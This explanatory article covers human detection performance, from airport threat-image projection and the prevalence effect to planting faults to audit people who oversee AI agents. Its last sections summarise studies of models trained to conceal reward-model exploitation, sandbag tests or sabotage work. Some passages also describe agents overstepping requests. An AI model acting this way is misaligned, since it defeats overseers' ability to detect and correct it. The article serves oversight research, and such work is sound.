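1. The software picks one of about 1,000 stored X-ray pictures of threats. Around 60 percent of these showed home-made bombs, and most of the others showed guns or knives.
2. It inserts the picture at a random position in the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. It did this to 2.9 percent of images, or about one in 34.
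3. The screener presses a button if something looks like a prohibited item.
4. A message immediately shows whether the software had planted a threat. If it had, the screener checks the same bag again without the picture, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it hadn't, staff inspect the bag further.
5. The software stores each planted threat as a hit or a miss.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that screeners also get a message if they don't respond to a planted threat in time. They get no message after correctly passing a harmless bag.

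Airports often add up the results every six months. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low, and some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores.

### How many planted threats a reliable score takes

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted threats that 728 screeners saw over four years. To estimate reliability, they randomly split each screener's results into two halves covering the same period and measured how closely the two hit rates agreed across screeners. Reliability increased with the number of threats much as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The formula might not have fit, because every image is different and a screener's skill can change within six months.

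About 100 planted threats gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners caught fewer than 90 percent of them on average. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions that affect individuals. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 requires a test that is longer by a factor of

k = 0.9 × (1 − 0.7) / [0.7 × (1 − 0.9)] ≈ 3.86

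or about 386 planted threats. A reliability of 0.8 takes about 171. The average screener saw 345 in six months, so a typical half-year score is good enough to decide who needs training but falls just short of 0.9.

These numbers apply only if the threats are hard enough. A reliability of 0.7 took 93 threats in the first six months of the data but 189 in the last six. The average hit rate had risen, which left less room for screeners to differ. Random error in the scores shrank, but the real differences between screeners shrank more, so luck made up a larger share of the variation. A reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 threats in the later period, more than any screener saw.

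The researchers can't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had just learned to recognize the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of its pictures each year. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of them, starting with the easiest, when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

### Do the scores predict who finds real objects?

A reliable score could still measure only skill at finding pictures. To check, Buser and colleagues used 1,184 covert tests of about 470 screeners, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. They compared each result with the screener's TIP hit rate in the six months before and after the test.

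Screeners found the object in 79 percent of the covert tests. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP hit rate was associated with 46 percent higher odds of finding it (p < 0.001), with a margin of error from about 25 to 72 percent. If a screener with an average TIP hit rate passes a test 79 percent of the time, a screener one standard deviation above average would pass about 85 percent of the time, and a screener one standard deviation below would pass about 72 percent of the time.

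TIP scores therefore do contain information about real threats, but the difficulty of the test mattered much more. The odds of finding the object were 88 percent lower in the most complex tests than in the simplest ones. Hindsight may explain part of this gap, because airport staff reviewed the difficulty of each test after they knew the result. Buser and colleagues also cite earlier research that found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert tests in one data set and none in another.

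Screeners caught a smaller share of threats in covert tests than in TIP, so an airport can't assume that a screener who catches 90 percent of the threats in TIP would catch 90 percent of real ones. But covert tests can't replace TIP for ranking individuals, because each screener had only two or three in four years, far too few for a reliable score.

Neither measure takes false alarms into account. The airport knew how often screeners flagged bags without a planted threat, but many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A screener who flags bags readily will do well in both TIP and covert tests, so the link between them may partly reflect caution instead of skill. Some systems for checked baggage avoid the problem by showing complete pre-recorded images, including harmless ones. This doesn't work at a passenger checkpoint, where the screener can see that the bag on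 the belt doesn't match the image.

### Why people miss rare threats

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed about 20 percent of the threats when half of the bags contained one, and about 40 percent of the same threats when only 2 percent of the bags did.

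*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications and found that people require more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. The average shift in the response criterion was large (1.80 standard deviations), while the change in sensitivity was small and could be due to chance (0.13). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.80 may be an overestimate.

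Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2 and checks 1,000 bags, of which 20 contain a threat. The table shows what happens if the criterion rises from 0 to 0.5.

| Criterion | Threats missed (of 20) | Harmless bags flagged (of 980) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 156 | 159 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 66 | 72 |

The stricter screener makes fewer than half as many mistakes, because nearly all the bags are harmless. Becoming stricter when threats are rare is therefore sensible if all mistakes are equally bad, but not if a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary search.

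A stricter criterion may not be the only reason people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses in a 60-person experiment to drifting attention. People can also get so used to answering "no target" that they press the button too soon, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* points out.

### Planting threats changes the performance it measures

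Planted threats make targets more common, so they may also make screeners better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, using students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10 percent of the ordinary displays. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

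In a later experiment, 32 students searched for either a T or an O while a camera tracked their eyes. Planted targets raised the hit rate on ordinary displays from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. The students looked first at shapes resembling whichever target the researchers planted more often, but they did not inspect more of each display. A further experiment suggested that planting works by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone.

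Because false alarms did not increase, Becker and colleagues conclude that planting threats improves sensitivity. This is hard to establish when false alarms are so rare. If the false alarm rate on displays without a target had been 1 percent, a shift in criterion large enough to explain the higher hit rate would have raised it to only about 1.8 percent.

Similar evidence comes from an experiment with airport staff, described by Hopkin in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Screeners searched several sets of images in which threats were rare and one in which they were common. They did better in the set with many threats, and the improvement lasted when threats became rare again. Planting may be no better than other remedies, though. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve sensitivity over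 double screening, in which two people check each image.

If planting threats makes screeners more alert, this is mainly a benefit for an airport that plants them all the time. Its screeners are also more alert to real weapons, and the score describes them in the conditions in which they actually work. But for an organization that plants threats for a week and then stops, the effect is a flaw in the measurement, because the score describes inspectors when they are more alert than usual.

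The benefit also has limits. Even with threats in 2.9 percent of images, screeners work in conditions that most laboratory studies would class as low prevalence. Buser and colleagues add that screeners who only see planted threats may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the message shows that nothing was planted. They recommend regular covert tests partly to remind screeners that a threat can be real.

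An airport could measure the effect of planting by randomly assigning teams to different planting rates, such as 1 and 4 percent, and comparing their results in covert tests. TIP scores alone would not be enough, because they don't measure how well screeners detect threats when nobody is planting any.

### Can screeners recognize a planted threat?

TIP would be a poor test if screeners could tell the planted threats from real ones. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger interviewed nine screeners. None had noticed a sound or delay that gave a planted threat away, but several said that some images looked wrong. Another 51 screeners then rated 600 images from the airport's system. By their ratings, 24 percent of the images contained a visible error, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe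 or lay at an odd angle to the items around it. In 26 percent, the scenario was unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34 percent of the images. The figure was 65 percent for threats among loose items in a tray but only 8 percent for threats in bags.

However, a planted threat can look wrong without being easier to find. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search the same 600 images with and without the threats. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because people notice the flaw only after finding the threat. But the miss rate for threats at an odd angle was about 6.5 percentage points lower. About one image in six had this problem, so the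 researchers estimate that removing it would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

A bigger problem is that the software often puts threats where they are easy to see. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images with few overlapping objects, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. A real attacker would presumably choose a cluttered bag. The researchers did not assign the errors at random, so their estimates depend on adjusting correctly for clutter and other differences between images. The ratings cover only errors that screeners consciously notice.

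### What carries over to reviewing an agent's work

A company could run a similar audit of the people who review an AI agent's work, by planting faults in ordinary tasks and recording who catches them. A missed fault has to be harmless, as it is in TIP, where a planted bomb is only a picture. If an overseer approves a planted payment to the wrong account, for example, a separate safeguard has to stop the money from leaving. The company should also replace faults that have become too easy or familiar, and check the scores against an independent test, as airports do with covert tests. It can improve on TIP by having experts confirm that some of the tasks without planted faults are sound, which would let it count false alarms.

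The number of planted faults is harder to copy. Screeners see so many bags that each can easily be tested with 100 planted threats in six months. If an overseer reviews 20 tasks a day and 2.9 percent contain a planted fault, 100 faults take about 170 working days and 386 take more than two years. Planting a fault in every fifth task would reduce this to 25 and 97 days, but overseers would expect faults much more often and might become far more suspicious than usual. The company could partly avoid this trade-off by measuring groups of overseers instead of individuals.

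Unlike a bag, a live agent may also correct a planted fault when the overseer asks about it. The overseer may need to compare several steps of the agent's work to see a fault, whereas a screener makes a single decision about each image.

The biggest difference is that airports know what they are looking for. The list of prohibited items is long and sometimes changes, and bombs come in many shapes, but the main categories are clear. An agent, however, may have new kinds of faults. A company can easily plant a wrong amount in an expense record, because people already know about such errors, but it may not think to plant a case where the agent splits one large payment into several small ones that don't require approval.

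Inspectors who are good at finding familiar faults may not be good at finding new ones. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for two kinds of target, but the researchers planted only one kind. The students improved only at finding that kind. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a similar problem in a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. When an item appeared more than 1 percent of the time, players found it in 92 percent of cases. They found the 30 rarest items, which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, in only 27 percent of cases. Planting more faults of the usual kinds therefore may not help overseers find a kind they have hardly ever seen, and could even draw their attention away from it.

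A company can test this by keeping some kinds of fault out of its regular audit and planting each kind only once or twice per overseer. If overseers catch 85 percent of the regular faults but only 50 percent of equally severe and visible faults from the reserved kinds, the regular score overstates how well they would handle unfamiliar faults. Even the 50 percent may be too high, because someone at the company had to think of the reserved faults before planting them.

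## People who oversee software agents

A person who oversees a software agent often has other work to do at the same time, and the agent is right often enough that checking it can seem a waste of effort. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured how these conditions affect people's attention. Forty people operated a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The researchers set the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected, to stay constant at a high or low level or to switch between the two every ten minutes.

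After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference.

Steady reliability can reduce checking because each check takes time from other work and usually finds nothing. Suppose a check takes two minutes and reveals half of all errors. If one piece of work in five is wrong, an overseer finds an error for every 20 minutes of checking. If one in 50 is wrong, it takes 200 minutes. Overseers have to guess the error rate from experience, and a steady record lets them settle on a guess and a checking habit. This drop in checking resembles the prevalence effect, but the rarity of errors probably doesn't fully explain it, because one of the constant-reliability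 routines had low reliability and left plenty of failures to find.

Checking less may be sensible while the agent's work stays the same, but it becomes dangerous when the agent gets a harder task and the overseer doesn't notice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

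### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied the same problem with a software agent. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The behaviour parameter was the quality of the agent's first solution, which had three settings:

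- A correct solution met all the requirements.
- A silently defective solution broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing in their work.
- A visibly failing solution did not pass the checks, and a comment explained the problem.

The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They received each kind of solution once in the first three tasks, then saw how their own three solutions had performed. They received each kind once more in three new tasks.

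One task was to total members' charges and refunds. The silently defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who tested it with a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero total instead of zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39 percent. They did more than run the required checks in 65 cases, but in 23 the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Participants examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognized the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They resolved the other two of the 28 without a targeted test.

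The most common failure was not knowing what to test. In five cases, participants had the evidence of the defect but misread it. An experimenter who recorded only whether people ran extra tests would have rated nearly all of them as attentive.

Participants were also confident when they were wrong. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 unresolved cases that had ratings. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones, and in the second it was 4.22 and 3.94. A company that asked its overseers how sure they were would therefore learn little about which defects they had missed.

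Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But people who tended to rate themselves highly did not generally check more, so the ratings are a poor way to compare overseers.

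Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The longer time includes repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have helped.

### How well the results hold up

The 39 percent average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants resolved 9 of 12 defects in the billing task but 1 of 12 in the class timetable task, where the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. After allowing for chance, the six resolution rates still have a standard deviation of roughly 19 percentage points. The choice of defects alone therefore gives the average a margin of error of about 15 points either way (1.96 × 19/√6), however many programmers take part.

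Defects were also far more common than an overseer would normally expect, since two thirds of the agent's first solutions were wrong. Participants may have noticed this. One said that after seeing the first round's results, they suspected a trap in the questions and checked more thoroughly. The share of silent defects resolved rose from 10 of 36 (28 percent) in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. The first-round figure is probably the better guide to how people oversee an agent they have no special reason to doubt.

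Participants may have become better judges of code or just more suspicious, and the researchers don't report how often participants found fault with the 72 correct solutions. The reported results favour better judgment, because participants did extra checks about equally often in both rounds (92 and 91 percent of cases) but recognized the defect in 31 percent of cases in the first round and 54 percent in the second.

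Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct solution came in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful, but only until the agent next gets something right.

The second percentage comes from only six people. Dissanayake and colleagues report a p-value of 0.046 for the difference, using a test that accounts for each person doing more than one task. If those six people had resolved one more defect, a simple test that treats the tasks as independent would give a p-value of about 0.14. The two groups also met different mixtures of easy and hard defects. The difference remained significant after an adjustment for this, but the adjustment relies on rough estimates of difficulty, based on about 12 attempts at each defect. The researchers call the result suggestive.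 It agrees with the flight-simulator experiment, where people did better with a routine that kept changing.

### Why one planted fault can't grade a person

Suppose a company plants the timetable defect in one programmer's work and the billing defect in another's. Even if the two programmers are equally good, the most likely result is that the first misses the defect and the second catches it, because the timetable defect is much harder to catch.

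Giving every overseer the same fault would make the comparison fairer, but chance would still strongly affect the result. An overseer who catches 60 percent of such faults will miss a given one 40 percent of the time, and an overseer who catches 20 percent will sometimes catch it.

Even two defects per programmer reveal little about individual skill. The published totals imply that, of the 35 programmers with two usable results, 6 resolved both silent defects, 16 resolved one and 13 resolved neither. If every programmer had the same 39 percent chance of resolving each defect, the expected numbers would be about 5, 17 and 13, which nearly match the actual results.

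The programmers did differ, though. Those who rated themselves advanced in Python resolved 57 percent of silent defects, intermediates 39 percent and beginners 17 percent. These averages combine many people's results, which is why they can show a difference that two faults per person can't. (Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.)

### What overseers see of the agent's work

If people miss faults because they don't know where to look, a better display might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and displays a trace, a record of its steps with text and screenshots.

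In the first study, people gave the agent three set tasks and could watch, correct or take over from it. Sixteen of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive.

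For the second study, the researchers replaced live work with finished answers, some of them wrong, and asked people to judge whether each was correct. They tried three summaries of the trace. The flowchart showed the agent's steps. The citation version explained the answer in a short text linked to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and any assumptions the agent had made.

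The third study compared the original trace alone with the same trace plus an improved specification that linked each requirement to the evidence.

| Study and display | Wrong answers identified | Average time per answer | Average confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: flowchart | 39% | 391 s | not measured |
| Second: citation | 52% | 390 s | not measured |
| Second: specification | 65% | 525 s | not measured |
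| Third: original trace | about 54% | 233 s | 4.17 |
| Third: trace with specification | 54% | 221 s | 4.60 |

The second study can't establish that the specification is best, because each display came with its own tasks. The people who used the specification also took longest, so extra time may explain some of their success. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because it can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried out one step badly.

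The third study balanced the tasks between the two displays. Overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper doesn't report the percentages of wrong answers people identified, but its averages imply that they identified 13 of 24 with the specification and apparently the same number with the trace alone. The gain in accuracy seems to come from two fewer false alarms.

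With the specification, people who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds instead of 271, but people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.82 instead of 3.64. This increase is the study's largest effect on confidence, although its margin of error extends almost to zero.

The green check marks in the specification may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a check mark. A developer could avoid this by basing the marks on an independent record of what the agent did.

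The last two studies used only finished answers, so their results are about reviewing work after it is done. An overseer who has to approve an action while the agent waits has less time and can't see how the task turns out.

### Refusing unsafe actions and sound ones

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval decisions with 80 volunteers. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor the totals of some invoices but nothing else. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so overseers can spot the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

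Each volunteer used one of four displays to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first, a basic prompt, briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of all earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoices. The last two columns show sensitivity and response criterion, calculated from the published totals.

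| Display | Unsafe requests refused | Sound requests refused | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Linked consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People with fuller displays were better at telling unsafe requests from sound ones, but they also needed less evidence to refuse. Scoring only the responses to unsafe requests would have exaggerated the improvement in judgment.

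Most of the gain came from adding information. After statistical adjustment, the linked display did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The linked display showed no advantage when the violation depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with each display.

An experiment with code shows even more clearly why sound items matter. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognized 74 percent of correct assertions but only 49 percent of incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. They were equally confident about both, at around 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

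Programmers could hardly tell correct assertions from incorrect ones for either of two functions. For a function that matches parentheses, 82 percent of programmers rejected the incorrect assertion, but 82 percent also rejected the correct one. For a function that finds the common elements of two lists, only 10 percent rejected the incorrect assertion and 8 percent rejected the correct one.

Explanations beside the code did not help on average. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made programmers more confident than no comment did (4.25 versus 3.99), but not more accurate.

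### Choosing faults for an audit

A company that audits an oversight job should begin by listing what the overseer does. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) used interviews with 17 developers to identify four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Planted faults suit the last two best, because the company can put a known fault in a particular action or piece of code.

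The audit should cover actions as well as code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command that deletes a file may not show up in the finished code, so even a perfect review of the code could miss it.

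Reports of real accidents are a good source of faults to build into artificial agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to act without asking for approval, and in 31 the request for approval was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. Agents can also do more than they were asked to, as the simulated agent does in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

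Each fault needs a sound counterpart that looks similar, so that the company can measure false alarms:

| Kind of fault | Faulty version | Sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | Ignores refunds but passes the checks | Subtracts refunds |
| Harmful action | Runs a script that deletes the only copy of some results | Runs a script that deletes temporary files |
| Action beyond the request | Sends an email that the user asked it only to draft | Sends an email that the user asked it to send |
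| Forbidden combination of steps | Sends the auditor a file of raw invoices | Sends the auditor a file of totals |

A language model can produce many faulty programs. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a programming course, in which a model inserts a small bug into a correct solution. The system keeps a version that runs but fails a set of hidden tests. If the defect is meant to be silent, the faulty version should pass the ordinary checks and fail a stricter hidden test.

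Inserted bugs may be too easy to fix. After students' first buggy solution in a task, their next attempt succeeded 90 percent of the time if the bug had been inserted and 51 percent if it had arisen naturally. Those who edited the code typically changed 4 characters for an inserted bug and 24 for a natural one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the system inserted bugs only after the model had solved the problem. Still, an audit should include faults copied from the agent's own past failures as well as small inserted ones.

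The company should try out every fault on people outside the audit. A fault that nobody can find using the information on the overseer's screen tests the display more than the overseer. The audit should also use dozens of different faults, because the programmers' results varied so much across six defects.

### How often to plant them

Overseers who approve individual actions see far more items than those who review whole tasks. If a person handles 100 requests a day, two planted faults a day make up 2 percent of requests and add up to 100 faults in 50 working days. The company should add matching requests without faults at the same rate, and vary the gaps between planted requests at random so that nobody can predict the next fault.

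The timing of planted faults can also test whether a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. The company could randomly place each fault either immediately after a visible failure or one, five or twenty sound items later. To have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 50 to 30 percent in the share of faults caught, it would need roughly 90 judgments at each of the two positions being compared, and more if judgments by the same overseer or of the same fault tend to be alike.

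The agent's reliability should be a parameter too. In a simulated version of the job, one group could work with an agent whose visible error rate is steady, and another with an agent whose rate varies around the same average. Both groups would then face the same silent faults. This would repeat the flight-simulator experiment with a software agent. The overseers would also need other work to do, because the effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task.

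The audit should run at different times of day and continue for months, because a one-hour test of fresh volunteers can't detect fatigue or loss of skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that repeated requests produce "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and that long use of AI systems erodes the skills that oversight requires.

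### What counts as catching a fault

The company has to decide this before the audit begins. A reasonable rule is that the overseer must stop the action before it takes effect and identify what is wrong with it. The record should distinguish four outcomes:

1. The overseer stops the action and identifies the fault.
2. The overseer stops it for another reason, or for none.
3. The overseer obtains evidence of the fault but approves the action anyway.
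4. The overseer approves it without obtaining any such evidence.

The second outcome prevents harm but may reflect general suspicion, which will show in the overseer's responses to the sound items. The third calls for a clearer display or better training. The fourth suggests that the overseer didn't look or didn't know where to look.

An overseer may also approve an action and then reverse it. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted misleading lines among the code suggestions that students saw. They counted a suggestion as rejected if the student accepted it and then immediately changed or deleted it. This is reasonable for a line of code, but not for a payment, which may have gone through before the overseer reconsiders.

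Among the 55 students, those who accepted more suggestions overall also tended to accept more of the planted ones (rank correlation ρ = 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match). The planted suggestions may therefore have measured the students' readiness to accept any suggestion as much as their ability to spot a mistake.

Some overseers will have switched on automatic approval and will never see the planted request. The company should count these cases as misses, because a real fault would also have got through. It should record them separately, because they result from how the job is set up, and training overseers to spot faults won't prevent them.

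### Keeping planted faults harmless

The safest place for an audit is a sandbox, a copy of the real system that is cut off from it. It should have invented customers, passwords that open nothing, and no way to send messages or money outside. It should look exactly like the real system to the overseer, with the same volume of work.

If the company plants faults in live work instead, it needs a barrier between the approval button and the action. The barrier should check every approved request against a list of planted faults, block any match and show the overseer a simulated success. It shouldn't rely on software that tries to recognize dangerous actions. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor to block such actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent. That is a large improvement, but 5 percent is still too high for faults planted on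 purpose. Planted code should stay in a separate copy of the program that nobody can release, and a second person should confirm that it has been removed.

The company also has to tell overseers about planted faults before anyone acts on one elsewhere, for example by phoning a bank about a payment that never existed. Airport screeners get this message immediately. But the message may, like a visible failure, make the overseer more careful with the next few items. The company can delay messages when waiting is harmless, and record how recently each overseer received one.

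Overseers should know that they will be audited, but not when. Hutchison and colleagues didn't warn their students about the planted suggestions, because a warning would have defeated the purpose, and their university's ethics board approved the deception. Pădurean and colleagues told their students that the model was likely to make mistakes. A general notice is fairer to employees than secrecy. It may make them more alert, but as with airport screeners, that isn't a problem if the audit is permanent.

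If overseers perform poorly, the company has reason to change the job before blaming them. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating overseers to keep them attentive. The company could also give them fewer competing tasks, since people in the flight simulator caught failures very efficiently when they had nothing else to do. It can test either change by randomly assigning teams to the old or new arrangement, then comparing how many faults they catch and how much sound work they reject.

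## Red-teamers and auditors who search a model for flaws

A red-teamer has to find something to judge, whereas an overseer judges whatever request appears on the screen. A flaw may appear only in conversations about one country or with one kind of user, so the red-teamer has to think of trying those conversations. Researchers often call this work auditing when the aim is to uncover hidden or unintended behaviour.

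Because the job takes search as well as judgment, the chance of finding a flaw has two parts:

P(find) = P(encounter) × P(recognize, once encountered)

Suppose two red-teamers each find 40 percent of the flaws planted in a model. One encounters 80 percent of the flaws and recognizes half of those, while the other encounters 50 percent and recognizes 80 percent of those. The first needs help recognizing flaws when they appear, and the second needs better ideas about where to look. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to keep full transcripts and check which planted flaws appeared in them.

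A report of no flaws may mean that the model is sound or that the search was poor. Suppose half of the models a company tests have a serious flaw. If its red-teamers find such flaws 90 percent of the time, a model in which they find nothing still has a 9 percent chance of being flawed (0.05/0.55). If they find them only 20 percent of the time, the chance is 44 percent (0.40/0.90), slightly below the 50 percent chance before the search. The company can estimate how often its red-teamers find flaws by giving them models with planted flaws.

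This test should have the same time limit and instructions as the real exercise. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. They also simulated 22,500 attacks, using a language model as the attacker and varying its instructions. The length of the instructions and whether they included examples were among the factors that predicted how often the attacks succeeded. Because the attacker was a program, these results don't show how much instructions affect people. But a person whose instructions mention only medical advice is unlikely to discover that the model favours one country's foreign policy.

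### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with four human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They fine-tuned a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, followed the same three stages to build a public version:

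1. The model trained on synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for film recommendations or needless decimal places.
2. Further training rewarded the model for acting on these biases in conversation. The researchers left a few of the biases out of this stage.
3. A last round trained it not to reveal its objective under questioning.

The biases left out of the second stage provide a manipulation check. A model that had learned only a set of habits would not exploit these biases, but the public version did. The check matters because the teams had to find an objective, not just a list of habits.

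*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. A team could hardly have guessed such a specific objective, so their success is evidence of skill. But with only four teams, the long-run success rate of similar teams could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 99 percent. All four teams also investigated the same faulty model, so we don't know how often they would have reported a flaw in a sound one.

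### Sound models as decoys

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did include sound models. They gave a team of three or four people five models. They had trained two of the models to score below their true ability on some tests. The other three were sound, though two of these had harmless oddities that might attract suspicion. The team spent up to 160 person-hours on the models, then up to 80 more with permission to train them. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be hiding its ability.

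| Model | Hiding its ability? | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin flips would have got 2.5 right on average. It wrongly suspected all three sound models in the first phase and two of them in the second, errors that a test with only faulty models would not have revealed. Permission to train the models helped the team identify Cedar as faulty and Maple as sound, but it ran out of time before training Yew. One team and five models are too few to estimate a success rate.

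A single auditor did much better in Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Three of the five models had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, and two were sound. After an automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, the auditor, who was one of the researchers, classified all five models correctly within two hours. Coin flips would get all five right about 3 percent of the time.

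The agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its summary. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage by the other two as well, but this evidence got lost among thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The human auditor found these two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The most likely reason for the difference between the two experiments is that Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide what they were doing. But the people, tools and kinds of flaw also differed, so the comparison can't establish this.

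### Results from automated auditors

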